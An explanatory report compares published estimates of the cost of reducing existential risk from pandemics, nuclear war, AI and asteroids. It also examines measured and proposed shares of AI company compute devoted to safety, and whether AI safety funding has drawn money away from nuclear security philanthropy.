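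That comparison covers only attacks that kill up to 100,000 people and leaves out pandemics that kill millions. If a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, with 28 million deaths, came once a century, preventing a fifth of those deaths for $250 billion would cost about $45,000 per death prevented. That is about $900 per year of life, using the paper's figure of 50 years per person. Preventing extinction still looks cheaper in two of the three models, but by a much smaller margin than in the comparison with small attacks. Because the same $250 billion would provide both benefits, counting all of it as the cost of preventing extinction overstates the cost of reducing extinction risk by a basis point.

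Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave a much lower figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. According to a participant in the 2021 thread, the figure is for research on faster responses to new pathogens, and Cotra meant it as a conservative estimate. She thought work on AI was more cost-effective.

### Nuclear war

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* describes a field that lost much of its private money when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew, leaving about $30 million a year. An appendix estimates what doubling that money would achieve:

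1. Forecasters on the website Metaculus supply the chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. They expect 5 percent of such wars to kill more than 95 percent.
2. The world has 9 billion people. A war of the first kind kills 10 percent of them and a war of the second kind 95 percent.
3. Doubling the $32.1 million that donors gave in 2021 cuts both risks by 1 percent.
4. The cost is about $1,550 per death prevented.

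These inputs imply a chance of about 0.008 percent a year that a war kills more than 95 percent of humanity. Reducing that chance by 1 percent for $32.1 million works out to about $4 billion per basis point. Survivors might rebuild, however, so reducing existential risk costs more. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 existential risk over a century gives $32 billion per basis point. Smaller wars account for about two thirds of the deaths prevented, a benefit that the cost per basis point of existential risk leaves out.

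The 1 percent in step 3 is again the author's guess, and according to the appendix, the whole calculation depends on it. If doubling the money cut the risk by 0.3 percent, the cost would be about $5,000 per death prevented. Founders Pledge writes of measures against nuclear war that "we often simply do not know what would work best".

Two nuclear estimates from the research group CEARCH show how much such guesses can change a result. CEARCH found that lobbying for full abolition of nuclear weapons would save 248 healthy years of life per $100,000, or 40 percent of what a GiveWell charity achieves. Its *Shallow report on nuclear war arsenal limitation* estimates that lobbying for smaller arsenals would save 3.3 million years for the same money, over 13,000 times as much. The report counts 29.3 years per death, so this comes to about 88 cents per life saved.

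CEARCH expects the higher figure to fall with further study, as its earlier figures did. It attributes this to the optimiser's curse. When researchers compare many uncertain estimates, the one that ranks highest probably does so partly because of errors in its favour.

### AI safety

NunoSempere divides the AI safety community's total cost to date by his estimate of how much it has reduced existential risk. He assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have each worked in the field for three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and guesses that they have reduced the risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduced, with a median of about $27 million.

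He guesses that the reduction is above 0.01 points because it is "not completely insignificant", and he chose 2 as the upper limit because he is sure that it is below 5. He counts only the benefits, although he thinks safety advocates may have done harm by drawing ambitious people's attention to how powerful AI could become. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspects that the reduction could be larger and the cost per person higher.

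The answers in the 2021 thread cover existential risk in general. Participants who started from the value of the lives at stake gave figures from $3.5 billion per basis point, counting only people now alive, to $100 trillion, with almost no discount on future people. Those are limits on what someone should pay, not costs. Answers based on what grants seem to achieve range from $25 million to $1 billion:

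- Linch would fund work at $100 million and leaned against it at $1 billion. He later called these figures off-the-cuff and thought the true cost was more likely to be higher.
- Another participant imagined that effective altruists lost $2 billion of their $50 billion, and guessed that existential risk would rise from 10 to 10.13 percent. That works out at $154 million per basis point.
- A third began at $50 million, then asked whether it would be right to take that much away from existing work in exchange for one basis point, and lowered the answer to $25 million.
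- A fourth assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants, and worked back to $34 million to $340 million. This participant warned that it was the wrong way to find a price, since the answer is built into the assumption.

NunoSempere also cites the default settings of a model from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6 percent. He converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. But 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the correct range is $133 million to $333 million.

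The low cost estimates also conflict with low estimates of AI risk. At NunoSempere's median, the $1.85 billion that AI safety may receive in 2026 would reduce existential risk by more than 60 basis points, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the entire chance of extinction from AI at 38 basis points. Anyone who shares their view has to expect a much higher cost per basis point.

### The estimates side by side

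The table converts the estimates to 2025 dollars, using American consumer prices. The ranges reflect only the inputs each author varied, so the real uncertainty is wider.

| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Cost per death prevented, people now alive | Source of the effectiveness figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, NunoSempere | $1.9M–$1.3B | $2–$1,700 | Author's guess |
| All existential risks, 2021 thread (answers based on what grants achieve) | $30M–$1.2B | $37–$1,500 | Participants' guesses |
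| Nuclear war, inputs from Founders Pledge and Ord | $4.7B–$38B | $5,900–$48,000 | Author's guess (1%) |
| Pandemic research, Cotra | $24B | $30,000 | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
| Solar geoengineering, AI Impacts | $130B–$1.3T | $160,000–$1.6M | Assumed equal to emission cuts |
| Health systems, survey, Millett and Snyder-Beattie | $160B–$6.6T | $200,000–$8.2M | Authors' guess (1%) |
| Health systems, past attacks and wars | $23T–$66T | $29M–$82M | Authors' guess (1%) |
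| Health systems, laboratory research | $41T–$2,000T | $51M–$2.6B | Authors' guess (1%) |
| Asteroids, Matheny | $6.2T | $7.8M | Assumed (50%) |
| Asteroids, AI Impacts | $6.7T | $8.4M | Matheny's 50% |

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote *High risk, low reward*, argues that calculations which count future generations tend to make three mistakes.

One mistake is to confuse this century's risk with the risk over all time. If humanity faces a 1 percent risk every century, its chance of lasting another 1.6 million years is practically zero. Raising that chance to just 0.01 percent would require holding the risk below 0.06 percent in every one of 16,000 centuries. Removing a basis point from the total risk is therefore a far greater achievement than removing one from this century's risk. Most of the estimates above cover about a century, so they largely avoid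 this mistake, but Linch's question in the 2021 thread didn't specify a period.

Some estimates also ignore later risks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that if their programme prevents extinction, nothing else will end humanity for about a million years. In the model from *High risk, low reward*, humanity lasts on average only about 100 centuries after surviving this one if the risk stays at 1 percent per century, and about six if it stays at 1 in 6. The table shows how this changes the cost per year of life, in the original 2017 dollars.

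| Risk model | No later risk | 1% per century | 1 in 6 per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13–$5 | $13–$500 | $210–$8,300 |
| Past attacks and wars | $18–$50 | $1,800–$5,000 | $30,000–$83,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $3,100–$160,000 | $52,000–$2.6M |

A charity that saves a life for $5,000 spends about $100 per year of life if each person saved lives 50 more years. If existential risk is 1 in 6 every century, the cost of reducing it is more than $100 per year of life in all three models.

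Thorstad's remaining objection is that it is optimistic to assume a population of 10 billion forever, since many countries already have too few births to replace their people. If the population halved every century, the future would contain about 5,000 times fewer years of life than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, and each would cost about 5,000 times as much to save.

Defenders can reply that today's dangers may be temporary. If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity gets through this century and is then safe for a million years, the expected future is at least a tenth of the original figure, so the costs rise at most tenfold. The reply therefore depends mainly on the chance of lasting safety, which Thorstad doubts anyone has shown to be high. On population, NunoSempere replies that assuming a constant number of people gives a low estimate of the future's value.

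The objections do not affect the cost per death prevented among people now alive, which does not count future people. They are a serious problem for Matheny, and for Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose programmes look expensive if future generations are not counted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that when they discount the future, their programme is less cost-effective than ordinary health care under their two lower risk estimates.

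### The comparison with global health

For donors who count only people now alive, the threshold is a cost of less than $4 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk reduction. The AI safety estimate is below that threshold, as are the thread's answers based on what grants achieve. Founders Pledge's nuclear estimate is below it only if the smaller wars are included, and the other estimates are not.

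In the 2021 thread, one participant wrote that reducing existential risk easily beats GiveWell's charities even at Cotra's figure of $20 billion per basis point. Linch calculated that this comes to $25,000 per life, about five times the cost for the best of those charities. The participant then narrowed the claim to people who think the long-term future matters a great deal.

GiveWell's charities can point to trials and count the deaths they prevent, while NunoSempere's estimate for AI safety is a guess. His median comes to about $35 per death prevented, some 140 times cheaper than the health charities' $5,000. If he overestimated what AI safety work achieves by more than that factor, the health charities would be the better choice, and his own guess covers a 200-fold range. However, a health grant can't protect everyone at once, so a donor who cares about humanity's survival for its own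 sake may accept worse odds.

### Whether the estimates can rank the causes

A few comparisons would hold even if the estimates were far off. To match Matheny's estimate of the cost of reducing asteroid risk, the $656 million that donors and government institutes gave to AI safety in 2025 would have to lower the risk of extinction by only about one in 100 million. Few people think it did less than that, apart from those who think the work does harm. But this comparison covers only asteroids that could cause extinction, and much of the reason for asteroid defense is to prevent smaller impacts.

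The ranking of AI and nuclear war by cost is much less certain. The lowest nuclear estimate is less than four times the highest estimate in NunoSempere's range for AI. If doubling nuclear philanthropy cut the risk by 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the cost would fall to about $470 million per basis point, well inside the AI range. Nobody has evidence that could show which percentage is closer to correct, so the figures can't show where marginal returns are highest.

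*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* compares AI safety with preparing for a disaster that shuts down industry, and finds with high confidence that an additional dollar is better spent on the preparations. Both of its models support this conclusion, although their average estimates of the preparations' cost-effectiveness differ by a factor of about 300.

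Some of the estimates also fail the ordinary tests that governments use. If a life is valued at $10 million, a programme can cost at most $8 trillion per basis point of risk reduction. Asteroid defense passes narrowly, but would fail at the lower values per life that most governments could afford. The health systems programme passes on the survey's risk estimate but fails on the other two, unless its protection against ordinary pandemics also counts, in which case it is a good purchase. The package that Shulman and Thornley propose is also a good purchase, at $40 billion per basis point.

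Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend paying for better estimates of the risks before committing large sums. That is sensible for biosecurity, where their three models differ by a factor of up to 12,500 and research on past epidemics could narrow the gap. For AI and nuclear war, the biggest unknown is how much spending reduces the risk, and better estimates of the risk itself would not resolve that.

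## Safety's share of AI budgets, measured and proposed

Four American technology companies plan to spend about $390 on data centres and other equipment in 2026 for every dollar that donors and government institutes may spend on AI safety. During one week in July, Anthropic used about $16 of research computing on other research for every dollar it used on safety work. The first ratio is about 25 times the second because they count different things. Proposals for safety's share range from 5 percent to a third, but they are shares of different totals.

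### What safety is a share of

Founders Pledge estimated from 2023 data that the world spent $250 on AI capabilities for every $1 on AI safety. Updating that ratio requires a measure of capabilities spending, and the available measures differ widely.

The largest AI budget is investment in data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. That is about 390 times the $1.85 billion that donors and government institutes may spend on AI safety this year. If the three largest donors gave only what they gave in 2025, the ratio would be nearly 1,000 to 1.

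Data-centre investment is a poor measure of capabilities spending, though. Many data centres serve customers or run ordinary cloud services, and their equipment lasts for years, while the safety total covers only one year. Spreading the $725 billion over five years of use gives $145 billion a year, or 78 times the safety total.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, broke down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

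| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |
| *Total expenses* | *$9.7B* | *$0.31B* | *$0.31B* |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' share-listing documents. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's figures from press reports of the company's projections and calls them somewhat speculative, but they agree with what Anthropic has since disclosed. Epoch AI estimates that customers accounted for 40 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates from the company's own accounts that paying customers were responsible for at most 38 percent.

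Anthropic's research compute cost $4.1 billion in 2025, six times what donors and government institutes worldwide spent on AI safety that year. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, at least $5.93 billion of it on training, research and internal use. If five companies each spent at that rate all year, their research compute would cost about $59 billion, or 32 times the safety total. The half-year figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which is based on the *Form S-1* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares.

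| Capabilities spending, 2026 | Safety spending, 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital spending, $725B | Donors and governments, $1.85B | 390 to 1 |
| Four companies' capital spending, $725B | The same plus $2B inside companies, $3.85B | 190 to 1 |
| Capital spending over five years, $145B a year | Donors and governments, $1.85B | 78 to 1 |
| Research compute at five companies like Anthropic, $59B | Donors and governments, $1.85B | 32 to 1 |
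| Anthropic's other research compute, 94% | Anthropic's safety compute, 6% | 16 to 1 |

The $2 billion is the earlier guess for company spending in 2025 under the broad definition, and the five companies are an illustration. Only the last row compares like with like, because both figures are for research compute at the same company in the same week. The three rows that put safety spending at $1.85 billion leave out safety work the companies pay for themselves.

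Adding these measures together would count some money twice. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips, so part of its computing bill helps to pay for the capital spending in the first row. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in Anthropic's agreements for computing, chips and data centres. That total covers about ten years, so it is not directly comparable with the four companies' smaller planned spending for 2026, and some of the agreements depend on conditions that may not be met.

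### Measured shares

The 6 percent comes from a post Anthropic published on 17 September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the post covers 13 to 20 July and puts AI-driven research at about 12 percent of research compute. The 6 percent is the most direct measure available because it is based on how the company used its chips. But as Gan notes, it relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Anthropic also decided what to label as safety.

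Safety's share of research compute in a single week can depend on whether a large training run is under way. Suppose safety uses 6 of a company's 100 research chips and one training run uses 50. If the company uses those 50 chips to serve customers when the run ends, safety's share rises from 6 to 12 percent without any increase in safety work.

Six percent of the $5.93 billion for the first half of 2026 is about $360 million, or $700 million a year. This is more than three times the $200 million assumed earlier for *all* companies' narrow safety work in 2025, so that guess may be much too low, unless a large part of what Anthropic labels as safety is really product safeguards. Safety gets about 4 percent of all Anthropic's computing, including what serves customers.

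Other companies have published nothing comparable, so outsiders have tried to infer their priorities from their blog posts and papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. It used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind.

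The trends are weak evidence about spending. Titles give little information about the work, and a one-page post counts as much as a year-long project. The count also missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research. Companies rarely publish work that improves their best models, because competitors would copy it, so safety's share of what they publish is probably much higher than its share of what they do. DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its chatbots, which lowers its safety share. The author thinks Anthropic's decline may only mean that its product teams now publish more.

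Counts of academic papers avoid some of these problems, since universities have less reason to hide their work. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. That figure is now old, and paper counts are a poor measure of spending, because a mathematical paper may cost a few months of one person's salary while a large experiment may cost millions of dollars in computing.

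Staff counts have the widest range. The 2023 overview's guess at the size of Anthropic's safety team came to 6 to 24 percent of the company's employees at the time. Safety's shares of staff and compute can also differ within a company. If a fifth of the researchers work on safety and use 6 percent of the research compute, their employer could truthfully quote either number, though each safety researcher would have about a quarter as much compute as a colleague working on something else.

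*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track their spending on people and computing, and how researchers use their time. It also proposes measuring whether automating research speeds up capabilities more than safety. That would be more useful than any of the shares above, because what matters is whether safety is keeping up with capabilities. It would also be harder to measure, since there is no agreed unit of safety progress.

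### Proposed targets

The best-known target dates from October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research had fallen far behind and deserved funding comparable to that for capabilities. But a company that spent a third of its budget on safety and the rest on capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities. Because the target also includes ethical use, a company could count work on fairness or privacy towards it.

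Three months earlier, OpenAI had made a narrower pledge of 20 percent of the computing it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and had set up a "Superalignment" team. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said that the team had been struggling to get computing. People who knew the team told Fortune that it never received close to 20 percent. In a letter to American senators that summer, OpenAI wrote that it still upheld the commitment and that it had always meant it for safety work across the company, not for one team.

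OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, even if kept in full, because it covered a fifth of the computing the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing doubled every year, that fifth, running for four years, would be 3.7 percent of all the computing it used in that time. If its computing doubled every six months, as Anthropic's computing costs recently did, the share would be 0.4 percent. The share would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

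In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan that uses compute shares mainly to slow AI development. It proposes that the US government require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. Companies could keep earning money from customers during the slowdown, and could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing to nonprofits. That minimum would start near 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise once the rules seemed to work.

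Another proposal, from November 2026, is to spend 25 percent on safety once AI reaches a set level of capability. The argument for that figure is an analogy with the cost of nuclear plants. The analogy does show that an industry can survive high safety costs. But nuclear regulators set standards for how safe a plant must be, and builders spend what it takes to meet them, so safety's share of the cost is a result of those standards. Applying the same share to AI assumes that AI is about as expensive to make safe as a reactor, and nobody knows whether that is true.

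The next table applies each target to Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. It ignores salaries, which the one-third target would also cover.

| Target | Share of what | Six months at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's measured share | 6% of research compute | $0.36B |
| AI Futures Project, starting level | 5% of all compute | $0.45B |
| OpenAI's pledge, if it covered current computing | 20% of all compute | $1.8B |
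| Bengio, Hinton and others | A third of research | $2.0B |
| AI Futures Project, later level | 25% of all compute | $2.2B |

The AI Futures Project's starting level would barely change Anthropic's safety compute, but its later level would multiply it by six. The 25 percent target is more demanding than the target of a third because it applies to all computing. Under the full plan, safety would receive five sixths of the computing that does not serve customers.

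### Who should give up the computing

Gan asks whether a company that gives safety more computing should take it from customers or from capabilities research, and how much the choice matters.

The model follows one company for 18 months, and the danger is a permanent loss of human control. At the start, the company's AI can fully automate coding, and by the end it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. The company's computing power doubles every six months. At first, 50 percent of it goes to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

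The risk at any moment is λ = [h(F) + k(F)F′]e^(−S). F is how capable the AI is, and F′ is how fast it is improving. h is the danger of each month spent at a given capability, and k is the danger of each further step up in capability. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of λ over the whole period. At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

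Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 units a month when safety has its usual 5 percent share. At any other share s, that rate is multiplied by ½ + ½√(s/5%). The first term represents learning that needs no dedicated computing, and the second represents learning that has diminishing returns. Raising safety's share from 5 to 14.8 percent speeds up learning by 36 percent. After 18 months the company has 2.11 units of knowledge instead of 1.55, which lowers the danger then by 43 percent.

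If a company takes computing for safety research from its customers, they lose some service, but the pace of AI progress doesn't change. If it takes the computing from capabilities research instead, progress slows, and safety researchers know more by the time each new ability arrives. But the company then spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research will eventually no longer need.

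In Gan's main case, customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months. No milestone may slip by more than a year. If customers give up a constant share, safety gets 14.8 percent of computing and the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. If safety instead starts with more than a third of all computing and drops to 5 percent by the halfway point, the risk falls to 51 percent for the same total loss of service. Early work helps more because it reduces all the danger still to come, and customers lose less by it because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

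The table gives the probability of catastrophe for the best schedules Gan found, at three limits on lost service.

| Service customers may lose | Customers give up all the computing | Capabilities research may also give some up |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 50.1–51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 28.2–33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 14.5–21.1% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether customers can use all the chips that are freed once capabilities research is finished. If they can, delay hurts them a great deal and slowing research is less attractive, but otherwise delay does them little harm. The choice between these assumptions hardly affects the risk when the limit is small. It matters a lot when the limit is large, because customers then have so little computing left that losing each further chip hurts them more.

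Gan's answer also depends on the share of its computing that a company spends on research. Above about 64 percent, slowing capabilities research is the cheaper way to fund extra safety, whatever happens to the freed chips. He calculates that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety by slowing research. The 73 percent includes free users. Without them, Tom's Hardware estimates a minimum of 66 percent, which is just above Gan's threshold and still includes the company's internal use of its own models.

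### How much of the result is assumption

The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain. The same example supposes that strict risk limits would lower the figure to 40 percent. Gan instead treats the 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore depends on a guess about how much a pause would help.

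For readers who find a starting risk of 75 percent absurd, Gan repeats the calculation with 25 percent, and the same kind of schedule lowers it to 14 percent. The schedule cuts H roughly in half both times because he assumes that a pause would remove the same proportion of the danger, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. Someone who thinks safety research is much less productive should expect a much smaller fall from either starting point.

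The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses the experts, for instance because AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. In one test Gan lets the danger continue, and a version of the policy with constant shares leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. He considers only one company, does not model how rivals would respond, and assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its chips. He also chose the limits on lost service himself, so a regulator can use the model to help decide where to find the computing, but not how large safety's share should be.

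Gan's best schedules begin with a large safety share and lower it, while the AI Futures Project would begin near 5 percent and raise it. The two approaches are compatible if regulators hold their trials now and have the high minimum ready before AI can automate coding, which is close to what the AI Futures Project recommends. They still differ on which months matter most. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late, when smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's model, increasing safety's share relative to customers' could make sense only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months.

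Gan's schedule also raises safety's share of computing from 5 percent to more than a third immediately. There may not yet be enough researchers to use that much computing well, so a slower start may be better even if the rest of the model is right.

### Ways to meet a target without more safety

A company that has to spend a given share on safety can reach it by relabeling existing work. At Anthropic, moving from the measured 6 percent of research compute to 5 percent of all compute would take about $90 million every six months, and staff could find that much by reclassifying some tests of new models as safety work. In a milder case, OpenAI interpreted its commitment to one team's research as a commitment to safety in general, which is much easier to meet.

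The companies also do not keep the accounts an auditor would need. Gan reports, citing Anthropic's filing, that the company plans its computing as a single pool and does not assess it by workload. The White House agreement of September 2026 sets no minimum for safety computing.

To discourage companies from counting capabilities work as safety work, the AI Futures Project proposes making them publish the code and results of anything that counts towards the safety minimum, with a few exceptions approved in advance. A company that used the computing for capabilities would then supply all the computing but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers would avoid testing the company's newest methods, because publishing would reveal them, and safety work on older methods may be less useful. Alternatively, outside auditors could check that the work is really about safety and estimate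 how much the company gains from it.

Safety work can also speed up capabilities, even when it is honestly labeled. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent directly on them. Since its plan leaves capabilities only 5 percent, this spillover doubles the effective amount. Gan finds that a regulator's not knowing whether such spillover exists can add up to 5.9 percentage points of risk, far more than not knowing how productive safety research is. Spillover also has a benefit in his model. If safety work also advances AI, moving computing to it delays progress less, so customers lose less and the regulator can justify more safety research.

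Safety's share of a budget also doesn't measure the quality of the research. In Gan's formula, doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth, even if researchers spend every dollar well. If they study the wrong problem, the same share brings no benefit. Shares can also mislead as budgets change. Anthropic's computing costs almost quadrupled in a year, so a constant 6 percent would have meant nearly four times as much money for safety. A company that halved its other research would raise safety's share from 6 to 11 percent without giving it any more computing power, though the slower pace might itself make people safer.

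The largest sacrifices companies make for safety may not appear in safety's share of their budgets. Anthropic said in its filing that it delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express. Such a delay means lost revenue and a smaller lead over rivals, neither of which counts as safety compute. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and notes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. A spending rule that applied to every company would remove the excuse that rivals might not do the same, whatever percentage it required.

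## Whether AI risk draws money from other catastrophic risks

Nuclear security lost its largest private donor, the MacArthur Foundation of Chicago, shortly before donations to AI safety rose sharply. The foundation decided to leave in 2020 and gave reasons that had nothing to do with AI. The evidence that AI takes money from other risks comes from smaller decisions. The largest AI safety donor declined to replace MacArthur, and another AI safety donor cut its support for research on feeding people after a nuclear war.

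### What would prove it

Work on AI risk *crowds out* another cause if it receives money that would otherwise have gone to that cause. Proving this requires showing that a donor or government moved money to AI risk and that it would otherwise have kept funding the other cause. Budgets can show that the money moved, but evidence of what the donor would otherwise have done has to come from the timing of the move and the reasons given for it.

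Suppose a foundation gave $10 million a year to nuclear work until 2020 and gives $10 million a year to AI from 2025. If it had already lost confidence in its nuclear programme in 2020, the AI grants did not draw money away from nuclear work. *Crowding in* is the opposite of drawing money away, and occurs when interest in AI leads funders to give another cause money it would not otherwise have received.

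### The fall in nuclear grants

The yearly totals below come from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. Manifold credits them to the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database run by an association of donors and Candid, an organization that tracks foundation grants.

| Year | Private nuclear grants, as Manifold lists them | Other counts for the same year |
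|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9M | |
| 2017 | $72.9M | $48.1M |
| 2018 | $83.7M | $51.9M and $81M |
| 2019 | $49.8M | |
| 2020 | $33.5M | |
| 2021 | $27.2M | |

These figures show grants falling by two thirds in three years, but they probably exaggerate the fall. The database's managers, Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group (2019), reported $48.1 million for 2017, a third less than Manifold's figure for that year. Foundations may report some grants late, which would make a year's total keep growing. If the 2021 total was as incomplete as the early total for 2017, the true figure for 2021 would be about $41 million.

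Starting from 2018 is also misleading. MacArthur gave about twice its usual amount that year, perhaps because it awarded several multi-year grants at once. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* gives the other two counts for 2018. MacArthur's share was 54 percent of the lower count and 45 percent of the higher one, or between $28 million and $36 million.

Averages are more reliable than single-year figures. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, puts private nuclear grants at an average of about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur gave roughly $15 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts the current total at about $45 million worldwide. Funding may have dipped between the two estimates, as *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a 2024 forum post, suggests a total of only about $30 million.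 The current total therefore seems close to the earlier average before adjusting for inflation, although Longview says that less than half of it goes to the work most relevant to catastrophic risk.

The growth in AI safety funding also depended little, if at all, on money from nuclear work. Even if all the money that left nuclear work between 2018 and 2021 had gone to AI safety, it would account for only about an eighth of the growth in identified AI safety donations from 2022 to 2025.

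### Why MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation had worked on global security since 1984. In 2015 it made nuclear weapons one of four "big bets", along with climate, criminal justice and Nigeria. Each was a programme with a time limit and a review halfway through. The nuclear programme aimed to end the production and stockpiling of the materials that fuel nuclear weapons.

The review in late 2020 led MacArthur to end the programme earlier than planned, as the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) confirms. Valerie Chang, who ran the programme, told Inside Philanthropy (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*) that neither the grants nor the political situation offered a "line of sight" to the goal. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, report that the foundation no longer thought it could realistically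 reach the goal by 2025.

MacArthur gave a last round of about $30 million to ease its exit. It made its final grants in 2022 and expected the projects to finish in 2024, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. MacArthur decided to leave about two years before ChatGPT's release, when AI safety was still a small field.

MacArthur may have had reasons for leaving nuclear work that it did not state, and it did later fund AI. In October 2025 it joined nine other foundations in a five-year, $500 million AI initiative covering democracy, education, culture, work and security (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). It is also starting a new "big bet" on AI, the economy and the workforce. However, its exit from nuclear work and its move into AI were five years apart, and little of the new money seems aimed at catastrophic risk.

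Foundations had also been leaving the field long before anyone gave much money to AI safety. Persbo and Seyle cite a count of 75 foundations making grants on international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the 2000s. As the Cold War receded, donors turned to terrorism and civil wars, and some thought arms control had stalled. Persbo and Seyle also blame the field, which attracted few new people and ideas and did not adapt when donors asked for evidence of results.

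### Donors who chose AI

Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview planned to give about $10 million. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Longview changed its announcement to say the amount was undecided while it looked for new funders. The timing suggests that FTX money was meant to pay for at least part of the programme. If so, the first attempt to replace MacArthur fell short because of FTX's bankruptcy rather than competition from AI.

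Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, could have replaced MacArthur's $15 million a year, which is less than 4 percent of what Coefficient is estimated to have given to AI safety in 2025. Instead, it raised its standard for new grants and concentrated on AI and biosecurity. This fits the claim that AI crowds out nuclear work, but nuclear groups never had this money. It would prove the claim only if Open Philanthropy would have funded those groups had there been no AI risk, and it might have given the money to biosecurity.

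In a discussion of *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, its author suggested that grantmakers' time was part of the reason. Opening a new area for small grants takes staff time that could go to larger grants in an area they already know. Even a donor with plenty of money may therefore neglect a small field because its staff are busy with a larger one. The author also leaned towards thinking that AI and engineered pandemics were more pressing than nuclear security, so Open Philanthropy may have made the right choice.

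The closest thing to a direct transfer involves ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter or another global shock. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (2025) reports that it had to halve its budget because the Survival and Flourishing Fund made a large cut to its funding. The fund's AI safety grants rose from about $7 million in 2022 to about $35 million in 2025. *ALLFED emergency appeal*, which sought $800,000 for 2025, says funding priorities were shifting toward AI safety.

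In this case, one donor cut funding for one cause while giving more to AI than it had a few years before. This doesn't prove that AI drew the money away, because the donor's reason for the cut is unknown. A fundraising appeal is weak evidence of that reason, since the donor may have had doubts about the grantee. The $800,000 is also only about 2 percent of what the fund gave to AI safety in 2025, so the fund could probably have afforded both.

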